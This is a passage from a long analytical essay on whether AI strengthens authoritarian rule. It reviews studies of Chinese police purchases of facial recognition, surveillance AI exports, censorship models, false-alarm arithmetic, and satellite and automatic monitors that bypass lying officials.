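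This pattern alone doesn't show that unrest caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city might have both more disputes and a better-funded police force. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to find unrest that was unrelated to a city's economy or its police. Bad weather can cause hardship that people blame on officials, and it also affects how easily people can gather. If police buy more AI after unrest that the weather helped bring about, the unrest is probably the cause.

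Weather alone predicted unrest poorly, because on most days nobody is planning to protest. Beraja and colleagues combined 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. A statistical procedure then picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere was among the strongest predictors.

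Using only the unrest that these combinations predicted, they found a larger effect, equivalent to about 1.3 extra contracts. The size is uncertain because the procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 different splits was about 0.8. The method also assumes that weather affects police purchases only through unrest. Storms can also reduce incomes and tax revenue, but allowing for both hardly changed the result.

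### Does the technology prevent protest?

Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of it could wrongly suggest that AI causes unrest. To avoid this, Beraja and colleagues tested whether protest-friendly weather led to less protest in places where the police already had more AI.

Police AI weakened the effect of such weather. If a spell of it would produce ten extra events in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, it would produce between seven and eight in a prefecture with one standard deviation more. The reduction was more than half where the police had also bought more cameras, though cameras without AI made no difference. AI bought by banks, schools and hospitals had no clear effect either, which suggests that the reduction came from the police systems and not just from having a modern local government.

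The evidence that AI curbs unrest is weaker than the evidence on purchases. The main estimate is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and prefectures that had bought a lot of AI may have differed in ways the study did not measure. GDELT counts only unrest that reaches the news, and police with better technology might also be better at keeping protests out of the papers. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors generally allow reports of local unrest, and that they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. Even if protests fell, the ruler could not tell from that whether people had become more content or only more careful.

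### What the contracts did for the firms

Beraja and colleagues looked at each firm's first contract from a security agency in a prefecture with above-average unrest in the previous quarter. They call these contracts politically motivated but acknowledge that they cannot observe the motive. Within two years of the contract, the firms had released about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Their output had not been growing unusually fast before the contract.

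About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops. Beraja and colleagues had a neural network sort the software by intended customer, and it agreed with human sorters 72% of the time, so the split is rough.

Any government contract brings money and connections, so the researchers also compared these firms with firms whose first contract, in a place with as much unrest, came from a body outside the security services, such as a hospital.

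| Software | Extra products within two years of a police contract | Gain over firms with other government contracts | Same gain, allowing for firm size and contract value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.7 | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| Commercial | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Government | 3.5 | 2.2 | −0.1 |

None of the figures in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Beraja and colleagues point out that contracts help partly through money, so controlling for contract value removes part of the effect they want to measure. That is reasonable, but it is still unclear how much of the gain comes from police work in particular and how much from being a larger firm with a larger order. When they used the weather to identify restless places, the total in the last column was almost the same, 4.1, and was statistically significant.

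Beraja and colleagues also estimate that facial recognition firms that never won a contract released about 24 more products in the two years after unrest in their home prefecture, more than twice the gain of the contract winners. They treat this as a sign that contracts may help other firms too. But firms based near a contract winner gained nothing, so it is more likely that places with unrest were also growing fast, or that the estimate, which is very imprecise, is too high. Local growth is less of a problem for the contract winners' results because most winners were based outside the prefecture that hired them.

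The contracts also roughly tripled the likelihood that a firm would begin exporting, an increase of between 3.2 and 3.9 percentage points. Economists often take exporting as a sign that a firm's products are competitive internationally. However, only 1% of the firms with politically motivated contracts exported between 2014 and 2021, which is about a dozen firms at most. Large groups with many subsidiaries also count for more in this calculation, so the finding is about a few big companies.

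### Using the same data twice

A police contract could help a firm's commercial business because the firm can use the same data for both. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) describes a firm that trains an algorithm on street video to track a person from camera to camera. The firm can then adapt the algorithm for a shop to track customers from aisle to aisle. Private firms have no good substitute for such data. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said in 2019 that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data.

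In simplified form, their model has two equations:

- commercial software = F(government data, private data, shared tools, staff on commercial work)
- government software = G(government data, private data, shared tools, staff on government work)

In the theory, a firm can use the same government data for both police and commercial products, because using data for one product does not use them up, but it must divide its staff between the two kinds of product. A police contract therefore helps commercial work by providing data and harms it by taking engineers away, and the theory does not determine which effect is larger.

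Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman could not see how much footage each firm received, so they estimated it from the number of high-resolution cameras per person in the prefecture that issued the contract. Over three years, firms whose first police contract came from a prefecture with many cameras per person released 1.9 more commercial products than firms whose contract came from one with few, a gain of 20.2% relative to their output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more government products. Contract value, local wealth and home-province connections did not explain the difference. More firms bid for the data-rich contracts, and they bid lower prices, as one would expect if they valued the data as well as the money.

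But the data explain only part of the gain. Firms with data-poor contracts released about 5.8 more commercial products over the three years, compared with about 7.7 more for firms with data-rich ones. The difference of 1.9 probably understates what data contribute, because even a police force with few cameras has some useful data. Still, much of the benefit could come from things any large customer provides, such as steady income and experience.

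The mechanism does not require a dictatorship either. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman mention Britain's National Health Service, which signed a contract with Amazon that could give the company medical data useful for its own products. Democracies also collect satellite and health data that they can share with firms. An authoritarian regime's advantage lies in data that a democracy would refuse to collect or share. However, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) warned in the working version of their paper that a surveillance state's demand for AI may distort innovation and draw resources away from other uses. In the published article, they add that giving data to selected firms could discourage new ones from entering the market.

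### How much of Chinese AI does this explain?

Beraja and colleagues describe the firms' new software as mostly "micro-inventions", improvements and applications of a known technology rather than breakthroughs. In Frey's terms this is more exploitation than exploration, and centralised states were already good at exploitation. The firms still did it well, and Chinese companies held the top four places in a US government ranking of facial recognition accuracy. Beraja and colleagues also say that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI "(yet)", and that repression is not the main reason for its AI sector's success.

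They call the relationship a self-perpetuating cycle, but they estimated its two halves separately. They did not test whether the products firms developed after winning contracts made later police systems better at preventing unrest. Preventing unrest would also weaken the cycle. Police bought more AI after unrest, and the effect faded in later quarters, so a police force that succeeded would have less reason to order more. National surveillance programmes such as Skynet might sustain demand, but central policy would then be driving it instead of local protest.

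Facial recognition is also unusually well suited to the data a police state collects. A camera records a person's face equally well whether they support the government or hate it, but frightened people change what they write, as Eddie Yang's study of Weibo posts showed. Language models need huge amounts of varied text, and millions of hours of street video are a poor substitute.

Most of the companies that now lead in Chinese language models did not grow out of surveillance contracts. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, four years after the contract records end, so they cannot have been among the firms studied, and DeepSeek's money came from a hedge fund. SenseTime, one of the best-known facial recognition companies, has also built language models but has not led the field. Baidu and Alibaba are less clear cases. Baidu's AI unit is in the sample of facial recognition firms, Alibaba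 built a traffic-management system for the city of Hangzhou, and both later released major language models. But both had earned most of their money, and gathered most of their users' data, from search or online shopping.

Success in facial recognition might even have slowed other work, if police contracts drew good engineers away from language and other technologies. Beraja and colleagues studied only facial recognition firms and say that they cannot measure this effect.

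### Selling surveillance abroad

The same research group later collected data on 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, mostly from company announcements and news reports (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*). China made 250 of these sales and the United States 215. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after allowing for its sales of other advanced technology. American sales showed no such difference.

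Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of greater unrest. Their purchases did not rise beforehand, and mature democracies did not respond to unrest this way. Chinese police did, so this evidence from different countries and different records strengthens the claim that rulers buy the technology to control unrest.

The evidence that it keeps them in power is much weaker. Of 21 such countries that bought an above-average amount during periods of high unrest, one became a consolidated democracy. Of 23 that bought less, five did. A difference of four countries could easily be chance, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the purchases caused it. They found that elections became less fair in countries that bought Chinese AI during unrest, but they think a government that is already tightening political control may do both. Arms purchases from China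 also rose at those times, and buying American surveillance AI during unrest was associated with a similar but less certain decline in the fairness of elections.

Most of the buyers could not start this cycle at home even if the cameras worked perfectly. Countries with no domestic investment in AI bought more of the Chinese technology, and any new products resulting from those sales would belong to the supplier.

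## Can AI tell a ruler what citizens think?

Police AI may have quietened some Chinese cities, but rulers have mistaken fear for contentment before. Nicolae Ceauşescu, the communist ruler of Romania, seems not to have known how unpopular he was, despite the informers of his secret police, the Securitate. On 21 December 1989 he spoke in Bucharest to condemn unrest in the city of Timişoara. Party officials had assembled the crowd, but people in it jeered, and film of the event shows his shock. Soldiers shot him and his wife four days later.

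The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma in a 1998 book. He reasoned that because frightened people hide their views, the greater a ruler's power, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid". Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, count Ceauşescu among the dilemma's victims.

Preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term for hiding one's real views in public, misleads citizens as well as the ruler. Each unhappy person sees only other people's public behaviour and may think that hardly anyone agrees with him. Kuran used this to explain why revolutions surprise almost everybody. In a group of ten people who all dislike the government, the first might be willing to protest alone. The second and third will each join once two others are protesting, the fourth once there are three, and so on up to the tenth, who waits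 for nine. The first person protests and nobody follows. But if the second becomes slightly angrier and needs only one companion, he joins, which is enough to bring out the third, then the fourth, until all ten are protesting.

A ruler who wanted to predict this would have to know who disliked him and what each person would do if others acted first. People may not know how they themselves would respond.

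### When the dilemma arises

Gehlbach and colleagues turned Wintrobe's reasoning into a small mathematical model. A ruler is either popular or unpopular. Neither he nor the opposition knows which, but both start with the same estimate, p, of the chance that he is popular. Both then see a public sign, such as the mood of a crowd. People always cheer a popular ruler. They also cheer an unpopular one with probability q, which is higher in more repressive regimes. After hearing cheers, both sides put the chance that he is popular at

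p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising always keeps him in power but is expensive, though less so in a repressive regime that already has the men on its payroll. If he doesn't mobilise, the opposition can challenge him, which succeeds only if he is unpopular. Holding power is worth 1 and the opposition loses k by challenging, so it challenges when the chance that he is unpopular is greater than k.

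The invented figures below set p at 50% and k at 25%.

| Regime | Chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler | Chance that a ruler who hears cheers is popular | Cost of mobilising | What happens after cheers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 83% | 0.8 | The opposition stays at home and the ruler is safe |
| Moderate | 50% | 67% | 0.5 | He gambles on the cheers, and falls one time in three |
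| Severe | 90% | 53% | 0.1 | He mobilises, and over half the time he had no need to |

The ruler of the moderate regime gambles on doing nothing because that gives him a 67% chance of surviving, while mobilising would leave him with only half the value of his power. The ruler of the severe regime always mobilises because he loses only a tenth of that value by doing so. If the crowd jeers, every ruler mobilises, because everyone knows that he is unpopular.

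Wintrobe was therefore only partly right. In this model, a very repressive ruler doesn't know what citizens think but is safe. A ruler is in danger when repression is strong enough to make public displays of support unreliable but too weak to let the ruler mobilise easily. This middle range exists only if the ruler was fairly likely to be unpopular to begin with.

Managed elections help a ruler in the middle zone. He decides in advance which opponents may stand and where observers may go, so that he always wins if he is popular and sometimes wins if he isn't. In the moderate regime above, his best design lets him win two times in three when he is unpopular. After a victory, the opposition believes there is a 75% chance that he is popular, just enough to keep it at home. This raises his chance of survival from 67% to 89%. Rulers sometimes lose such votes, as Wojciech Jaruzelski did in Poland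 and Augusto Pinochet did in Chile. Ceauşescu never had this option, because Romanian ballots listed only candidates from a single official front.

Better information can make an authoritarian regime more repressive. If a police state is neither very easy nor very hard to build, a ruler who can hold managed elections chooses more repression than one who can't, because the elections replace some of the information he loses through repression. If a police state is easy to build, he may choose less repression than a ruler without elections.

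The model also gives a rough idea of what AI might be worth, though Gehlbach and colleagues didn't calculate this. Suppose a perfect AI told the ruler privately whether he was popular. He would ignore the opposition if he was and mobilise if he wasn't. After cheers, the value of his position in the moderate regime would rise from 0.67 to at least 0.83. In the severe regime it would rise only from 0.90 to 0.95, because a ruler who always mobilises has less use for the truth. Unlike an election, private knowledge also can't persuade the opposition that he is popular. And the calculation assumes that an AI can find out the truth from people who are hiding it, which is the point in dispute.

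### Surveillance in place of free speech

The political scientist Xu Xu thinks that a ruler can learn enough through digital surveillance to identify his opponents. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), Xu starts with a ruler who can't tell his enemies from everyone else, and so has to buy off the whole population, including the disloyal, with benefits such as schools and clinics. Once surveillance has identified the radicals, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

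Xu tested this by comparing Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. After the systems arrived, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu concludes that citizens become worse off when a dictatorship's information improves.

The fall in public goods is more informative than the arrests because it suggests that officials felt safe enough to spend less on keeping citizens content. The arrests show that the police had more suspects, but not that they had the right ones. The ruler in Xu's model needs to know only who the activists are, but Ceauşescu did not know what the millions of other citizens thought, and a government that cuts their services gives them a new reason for discontent.

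Surveillance may also change the behavior it records. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that constant monitoring makes Chinese citizens follow everyday rules because they police themselves and watch one another. The effect weakens as people get used to the monitoring and reassess the risk. A ruler who mistook the early obedience for support would then misread its decline as a loss of support. According to Talgatova's (2026) review of the field, *Information Control in Autocracies*, how such control affects opinion or stability over decades is still an open question.

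### Machines that learn from frightened people

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that machine learning will mostly return a ruler's own assumptions to him instead of telling him what citizens think. They treat every government as a feedback system that adopts policies and then tries to learn whether they worked. Democracies learn from votes, newspapers and opponents. Autocracies have weakened all of these, so a machine that reports what people want without letting them say it in public is very attractive to them.

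One of their examples is a model that learns to spot dissidents from arrest records. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two towns have equally many dissidents. Police search 200 homes in the first town and find two dissidents, and search 100 homes in the second and find one. The model rates the first town twice as dangerous, so the police send two-thirds of the next searches there and make two-thirds of their next arrests there. Each round of data appears to confirm the original mistake. Police forces in democracies fall into this loop too, but there the people it harms can complain in public and sometimes get it corrected.

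Farrell later called the claims in this essay plausible rather than proven. Autocrats also know about the problem. Farrell points out that they run opinion polls that only officials may read, and set up petition systems, to learn what the public thinks without letting the public learn it too. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Molly Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors similarly left much criticism of officials online and concentrated on deleting posts that might lead people to act together. The government can learn from the complaints that remain, but automated deletion makes it easier to remove them all.

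Eddie Yang's experiment with 10 million Weibo posts, which Farrell used against Harari, is the best direct test of whether repression makes a government's AI work less well. Yang and Roberts call the underlying difficulty the "authoritarian data problem". A censorship model learns to recognize dangerous posts from examples. People who expect punishment stop writing such posts, and censors delete many of the rest, so the model has fewer and fewer examples to learn from.

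In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang found that the model became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased. The loss of accuracy was greatest in political crises, when the ruler most needed the model. People then stop hiding their views, and their posts fill up with opinions and phrases that were rare in the model's training data.

The experiment concerns censorship, which is easier than measuring opinion because a censor only has to recognise forbidden speech, not know how many people agree with it. If self-censorship ruins AI's ability to censor, it probably does even more harm to its ability to measure opinion. But Yang's evidence comes from one country's social media, and a ruler can partly remedy the problem with foreign posts, as Yang did with posts from Twitter.

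Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, doubts that training models on foreign posts helps much. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Law (2026) argues that people inside China write about politics in puns, homophones and allusions that Chinese speakers abroad seldom need. A model trained on foreign posts therefore doesn't learn how people in China express dissent. He advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write as plainly as possible, so that censors can't collect coded language from their posts.

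Law also points out that platforms still employ people to decide ambiguous cases after software has filtered the obvious ones. Companies posted more than 1.7 million job advertisements related to censorship between 2015 and 2022, according to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*. Most of that period predates modern language models, so the figure shows the limits of older software.

The software may be better at profiling people than at measuring public opinion. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in a paper also titled *AI-tocracy*, tested an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company. Its decisions differed noticeably from those of human censors, and it was best at sorting information and profiling users on a large scale. Such profiles give the police a file on each person who speaks, but no information about the opinions of those who have learned to keep quiet.

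### Ten threats in a million people

Even when a model has good data, officials have to decide when it should raise an alarm. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a system that gives each person a risk score and alerts the police when the score passes a threshold. If officials lower the threshold, they catch more real opponents but also harass more innocent people, who may turn against the regime. Raising it reduces the harassment but misses more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They expect regimes to swing between the two errors, lowering the threshold around sensitive dates and raising it abruptly after a backlash.

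Anastasopoulos and Lian add that the dilemma is worst when real threats are rare. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans 1,000,000 people, ten of whom are threats. It catches nearly all ten, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 people, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. They say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, and that the perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach".

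The arithmetic does not support so strong a claim, because the number of false alarms depends on the accuracy, and accuracy can improve.

| Accuracy | False alarms per million people | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 99.99% | about 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 99.999% | about 10 | 1 in 2 |

At 99.99% accuracy, a country of 1.4 billion people would have about 140,000 false alarms and 14,000 real ones. China's roughly two million police officers could look into all of them.

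A regime might reach that figure without a better model by using a second system to check everyone the first one flags. If the second system is also wrong 1% of the time, independently of the first, the 10,000 false alarms shrink to 100. That independence is hard to achieve, because someone who reads foreign news out of curiosity might look suspicious to both systems for the same reason. The second check would then remove very few false alarms.

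A single accuracy figure also hides the choice that Anastasopoulos and Lian care about, which is how many opponents officials are willing to miss and how many innocent people they are willing to bother. In their example, only ten people in a million are opponents, so a system that never flagged anyone would be 99.999% accurate but useless. What officials do after an alarm matters as much as the number of alarms. A second check by software takes few resources and the innocent person never hears of it, while an arrest has serious consequences.

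Their case is stronger where it rests on people and data. Citizens learn which words, routes and contacts attract attention and then avoid them, so a model that was 99.99% accurate in January may be much less accurate by June. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare this to Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure becomes less reliable when it becomes a target.

The regime also has trouble finding out how accurate its system is. To be 95% sure that it wrongly flags fewer than one innocent person in 10,000, engineers would have to run it on about 30,000 people they knew to be innocent, without one false alarm. If they then tested it on ten proven opponents and it caught them all, its true success rate could still be as low as 74%. Banks can look for rare frauds because customers tell them which payments were fraudulent. The police get no such reports about dissidents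 they have missed, and a confession in custody proves little. A harmless person can also become a threat later, as the second protester in Kuran's crowd of ten did when he became slightly angrier.

The calibration argument therefore sets no absolute limit on prediction, but it gives good reason to think that a regime will not know how well its predictions work, and that they will work worst for people with no record of dissent. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect.

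### Health codes and blank paper

The main case is China's health code system. During "zero Covid", an app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red one could confine people to their homes. In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze deposits after a corruption scandal. Customers planned to travel there to protest, but their codes turned red. City investigators later found that officials had done this to 1,317 depositors. Local officials could use a system that the public had accepted as a health measure to restrict the depositors' movement.

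In November 2022 a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, which was under lockdown, and protests against the Covid controls spread to several cities. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to detect. The government dropped most of the controls on 7 December. Police detained some of the protesters.

Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as a typical swing from tight to loose control, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The health codes were meant to track infection, not to predict dissent, and the Henan episode was a deliberate abuse that a more accurate model would not have prevented. Beijing also had other reasons to give up, since a very contagious variant was spreading and the economy was suffering. The protests do show that China's already extensive cameras and censorship failed to stop people in several cities from discovering that they agreed with one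 another.

The health codes also show that false alarms hurt a regime when they disrupt many people's lives. In Truex's 2026 interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Pan argues that Chinese officials tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing anyone, which is how they came to intern people en masse. She attributes the 2022 backlash to lockdowns that made daily life worse for a large share of the population. The Uyghurs of Xinjiang, whom the state tracks through their phones, faces and risk scores, are a small minority, and surveillance of them has caused no comparable protest elsewhere in China. Roberts adds that a more accurate system might provoke less anger and so strengthen the regime.

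After the protests of 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven facial recognition cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but women kept breaking it. The cameras also did not prevent the protests of January 2026, which were the largest since 1979 and reached all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by shooting people, and the death toll may have passed 30,000.

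### Reading messages and talking to citizens

Yang's model and the health codes predate the spread of large language models, which can follow an argument, recognise irony and take instructions in ordinary words. Large language models were also trained on enormous amounts of text from countries with free speech, so a regime that uses one already has much of the foreign data that improved Yang's model. A censor who wants to catch blank sheets of paper can now write an instruction instead of collecting thousands of labelled photographs. Law's claim that AI cannot censor ideas "it has never read" is much less true of these systems, though somebody still has to notice the new idea first.

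Chinese organisations are moving towards using AI to monitor what citizens say. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had caught Chinese entities using language models to track anti-government posts. Later that year TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset for teaching a language model to find sensitive content. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, said such a model would control information far more efficiently and precisely than keyword filters and manual review.

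The language models inherit some of the old problem. Yang (2024) points out in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so most new text in Chinese comes from a censored internet. Baidu Baike, a government-backed encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, while the Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, has 1.3 million. A small amount of propaganda can also tilt a model. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers trained one of Meta's open-weight models on 6,400 news items that followed a state script. In nearly 80% of cases, its answers then favoured Beijing more than the original model's did. Nobody has tested whether such a model also misjudges what citizens think, but a ruler would have reason to worry that it does.

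Public posts are a poor guide to what citizens think. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) surveyed 523 Chinese social media users, and 90.4% admitted to censoring themselves at least a little. Governments also pay people and run automated accounts to post praise that looks genuine. Beijing could exclude its own paid posts, but it would find it harder to exclude those arranged by county officials who want their counties to look harmonious. Pan adds that language models produce text too, so the volume may grow as fast as the ability to sort it.

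Private messages should be more honest, and a language model could read all of them, which no secret police could do with human readers. But a ruler who reads them has to choose between listening and silencing. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a user of the messaging app WeChat who sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality. The message stayed on the sender's computer, vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. He learned that a machine was reading his private messages, and he posted about it on X. Someone learns the same thing from every deletion. A regime that only listened would get franker messages, but it would have to let people share their discontent and perhaps organise.

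Silent reading could work well for a time. People can't adapt to surveillance they don't notice, and many ordinary grievances, such as unpaid wages or a polluted river, are safe to mention. A language model that summarised millions of such complaints each day would probably give a ruler a better picture of daily life than Ceauşescu ever had. This is the most realistic improvement AI offers a ruler. It would be least reliable on whether people want him gone, because they are most careful about that subject.

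Chatbots could go further by asking citizens what they think. A government could have a chatbot interview a sample of citizens every week. It could also learn what worries people from the questions they ask chatbots, if it had access to the records. Millions of people now ask chatbots questions they might not ask an official. Weibo, for example, already uses a DeepSeek model to answer users' searches, and on some topics it gives them the official line, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025).

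Here too, the rules that keep the chatbot's answers in line with the government's views make it less useful for learning what citizens think. Pan was using DeepSeek to plan her relatives' visit to the Great Wall when the conversation touched on Mao Zedong, and the app erased the whole exchange, including the ticket prices. Users who have seen this happen will not confide in it about politics. A ruler could order a more tolerant chatbot, but he can't credibly promise that nobody will use what people tell it against them. People might come to believe such a promise if he kept it for years, but a single arrest based on a chat would end that trust, and his police would have good reasons to make one.

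## Can AI give a ruler true reports from officials and the economy?

Citizens hide their opinions from a ruler, and his own officials also mislead him, often about factual matters such as the size of a harvest or the number of people in hospital with an unexplained pneumonia. Their reports to him also affect their careers. This ought to be an easier problem for AI than public opinion, because the size of a harvest doesn't depend on what officials say about it.

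### Grain quotas and the Great Leap famine

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's famine of 1959 to 1961, most of them in villages. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) argues that a general food shortage can't explain these deaths. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, villages still had an average of about 2,330 calories per person per day, almost three times the 804 people needed to stay alive, so the food must have been very unevenly distributed. During the famine, but not in other years, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person.

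Meng and colleagues trace this to how the state collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance, using harvest figures that were often two or more years old, and took a larger share from productive regions. When a harvest fell short, the state collected the quota anyway. In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food, and one year in five both harvests are 20% below normal.

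| Region | Normal harvest | State takes | Left in a normal year | Bad harvest | Left in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 106 | 144 | 200 | 94 |
| B | 170 | 29 | 141 | 136 | 107 |

In the bad year the two regions together keep 201 tons, enough for both, but people in region A go hungry even though they have the better land. Meng and colleagues estimate that the fixed quotas account for 32% to 43% of the deaths. The estimate is rough because officials had falsified the harvest figures, so the researchers had to reconstruct the harvests from weather, soil, land area and population.

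Some local leaders reported too little grain, to please their villagers or keep the difference for themselves, and others reported too much to win promotion. A fixed quota gave them less to gain from lying, which Meng and colleagues suggest was one of its advantages for the central government. But it also meant that the government didn't act on honest reports. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned the leadership about the danger of famine. Mao dismissed him, and that autumn the state took a share of the harvest about 28% larger than the year before. It began a systematic response only in the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the victims had died.

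Satellite images can now be used to estimate a harvest within weeks, which would have been much better than relying on figures two years old. But these estimates would have helped less with Mao and his followers, who refused to believe low figures or blamed them on lax enforcement.

### Growth seen from space

Satellites have already exposed false economic statistics. Places get brighter at night as their economies grow, and a statistics office can't easily fake that. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported growth with night-time lights in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%, so a country growing at 2% would report 2.7%. Over those 21 years, it would report total growth of 75%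 when its economy had grown by 52%.

Martinez allowed for many differences between countries, such as their mix of industries, that might make lights and output relate differently in autocracies without any manipulation. The pattern of exaggeration also points to manipulation. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2022), he said that autocracies inflate public investment and government consumption, which outsiders cannot verify, but not trade, which other countries also record. Democracies overstate growth too. Ho Fai Chan and co-authors used the same kind of satellite data and found that overstating growth by 1% preceded a rise of about 0.5% in support for the incumbent.

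These published figures don't show that rulers were deceived, since a ruler may know the true number and publish another. But he can also frighten his statisticians into deceiving him. Stalin's government executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked their findings, according to a summary of Martinez's study by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he relied on electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead of his own province's GDP figures. AI could combine such records with satellite images to give a ruler a similar check on every county.

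### Monitors that officials could not edit

The best evidence that machines can bypass lying officials comes from air pollution in China. Beijing set targets for cleaner air and rewarded local governments for meeting them, but those governments also reported the readings. As Guojun He explains in VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020), such incentives encourage people to cheat as well as to work harder. In 2014 Beijing began to introduce automatic monitors that sent readings straight to the central government.

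*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared reported pollution just before and just after each city's monitoring became automatic. Actual pollution had no reason to change on that day. Across 654 such comparisons, the reported concentration of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres wide, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Under-reporting was worse in poorer cities, which would be hard to explain if the new instruments simply read higher than the old ones. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters once they saw the new figures, so the false ones had probably led them to protect themselves too little.

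The monitors contained no AI. They worked because their readings reached the ministry without passing through local officials, who then tried to interfere with them. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the monitors' intakes to lower the readings, and a court sent them to prison the following year. It also helped that the central government wanted accurate figures. Anyone could see the smog, and the American embassy had been publishing its own readings for Beijing since 2008, so false figures no longer fooled many people.

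### The network that Wuhan bypassed

China's disease-reporting network had a similar purpose. Local officials had concealed cases of the respiratory disease SARS in 2002 and 2003. From 2004, hospitals could enter cases in a computer system, and officials in Beijing could read them within hours. In November 2019, the national disease-control centre warned the public of pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald.

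A month later the network failed. By 30 December disease-control offices in Wuhan had counted 25 cases of a strange pneumonia, but hospitals had deferred to local health officials, who kept the cases out of the national system. The centre's director, George Gao, learned of the outbreak from social media after somebody leaked two internal documents. Staff entered the first cases on 3 January. Wuhan's health commission then told hospitals to count only patients who had been to a particular seafood market or had close contact with another patient. Doctors who suspected wider spread therefore could not show it in the official count, which hardly rose for most of the first half of January.

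Accounts differ on how much information reached Beijing. Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) reports that several laboratories' December test results went into the disease-control system but did not trigger a response. Hubei province, which includes Wuhan, insisted that it had passed on information promptly. Feng Zijian, a deputy director of the national centre, said that the direct reporting system was "not activated that expeditiously", according to Good Authority.

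The political scientist Dali Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, compares the network to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. He argues that China did not lack data. Several national laboratories were working on the virus in the first days of January, but officials and experts focused too much on the market and too little on spread between people. A better reporting system therefore wouldn't have prevented the part of the delay that came after Beijing knew.

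China has since rebuilt the system to depend less on any one hospital or city. New rules require it to combine laboratory results and fever-clinic visits with online drug sales, public reports and signals from social media. AI is well suited to finding a pattern in many weak signals, and a hospital director can't hide a citywide rush for fever medicine. Laws passed in 2025 protect people who report and let the government impose its strictest controls before anyone has identified the disease. Yang expects China to handle the next outbreak better, but thinks the first uncertain days will still be the hardest because officials who pass on bad news still risk their careers.

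### The anti-corruption system that counties switched off

Officials can also remove an AI system that threatens them. The journalist Stephen Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (2019) describes a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the party's disciplinary bodies built to find corrupt officials. It compared more than 150 government databases to find suspicious patterns, such as a sudden rise in someone's savings or a public contract in a relative's name. It could also check satellite images to see whether a village had built a road that Beijing had paid for.

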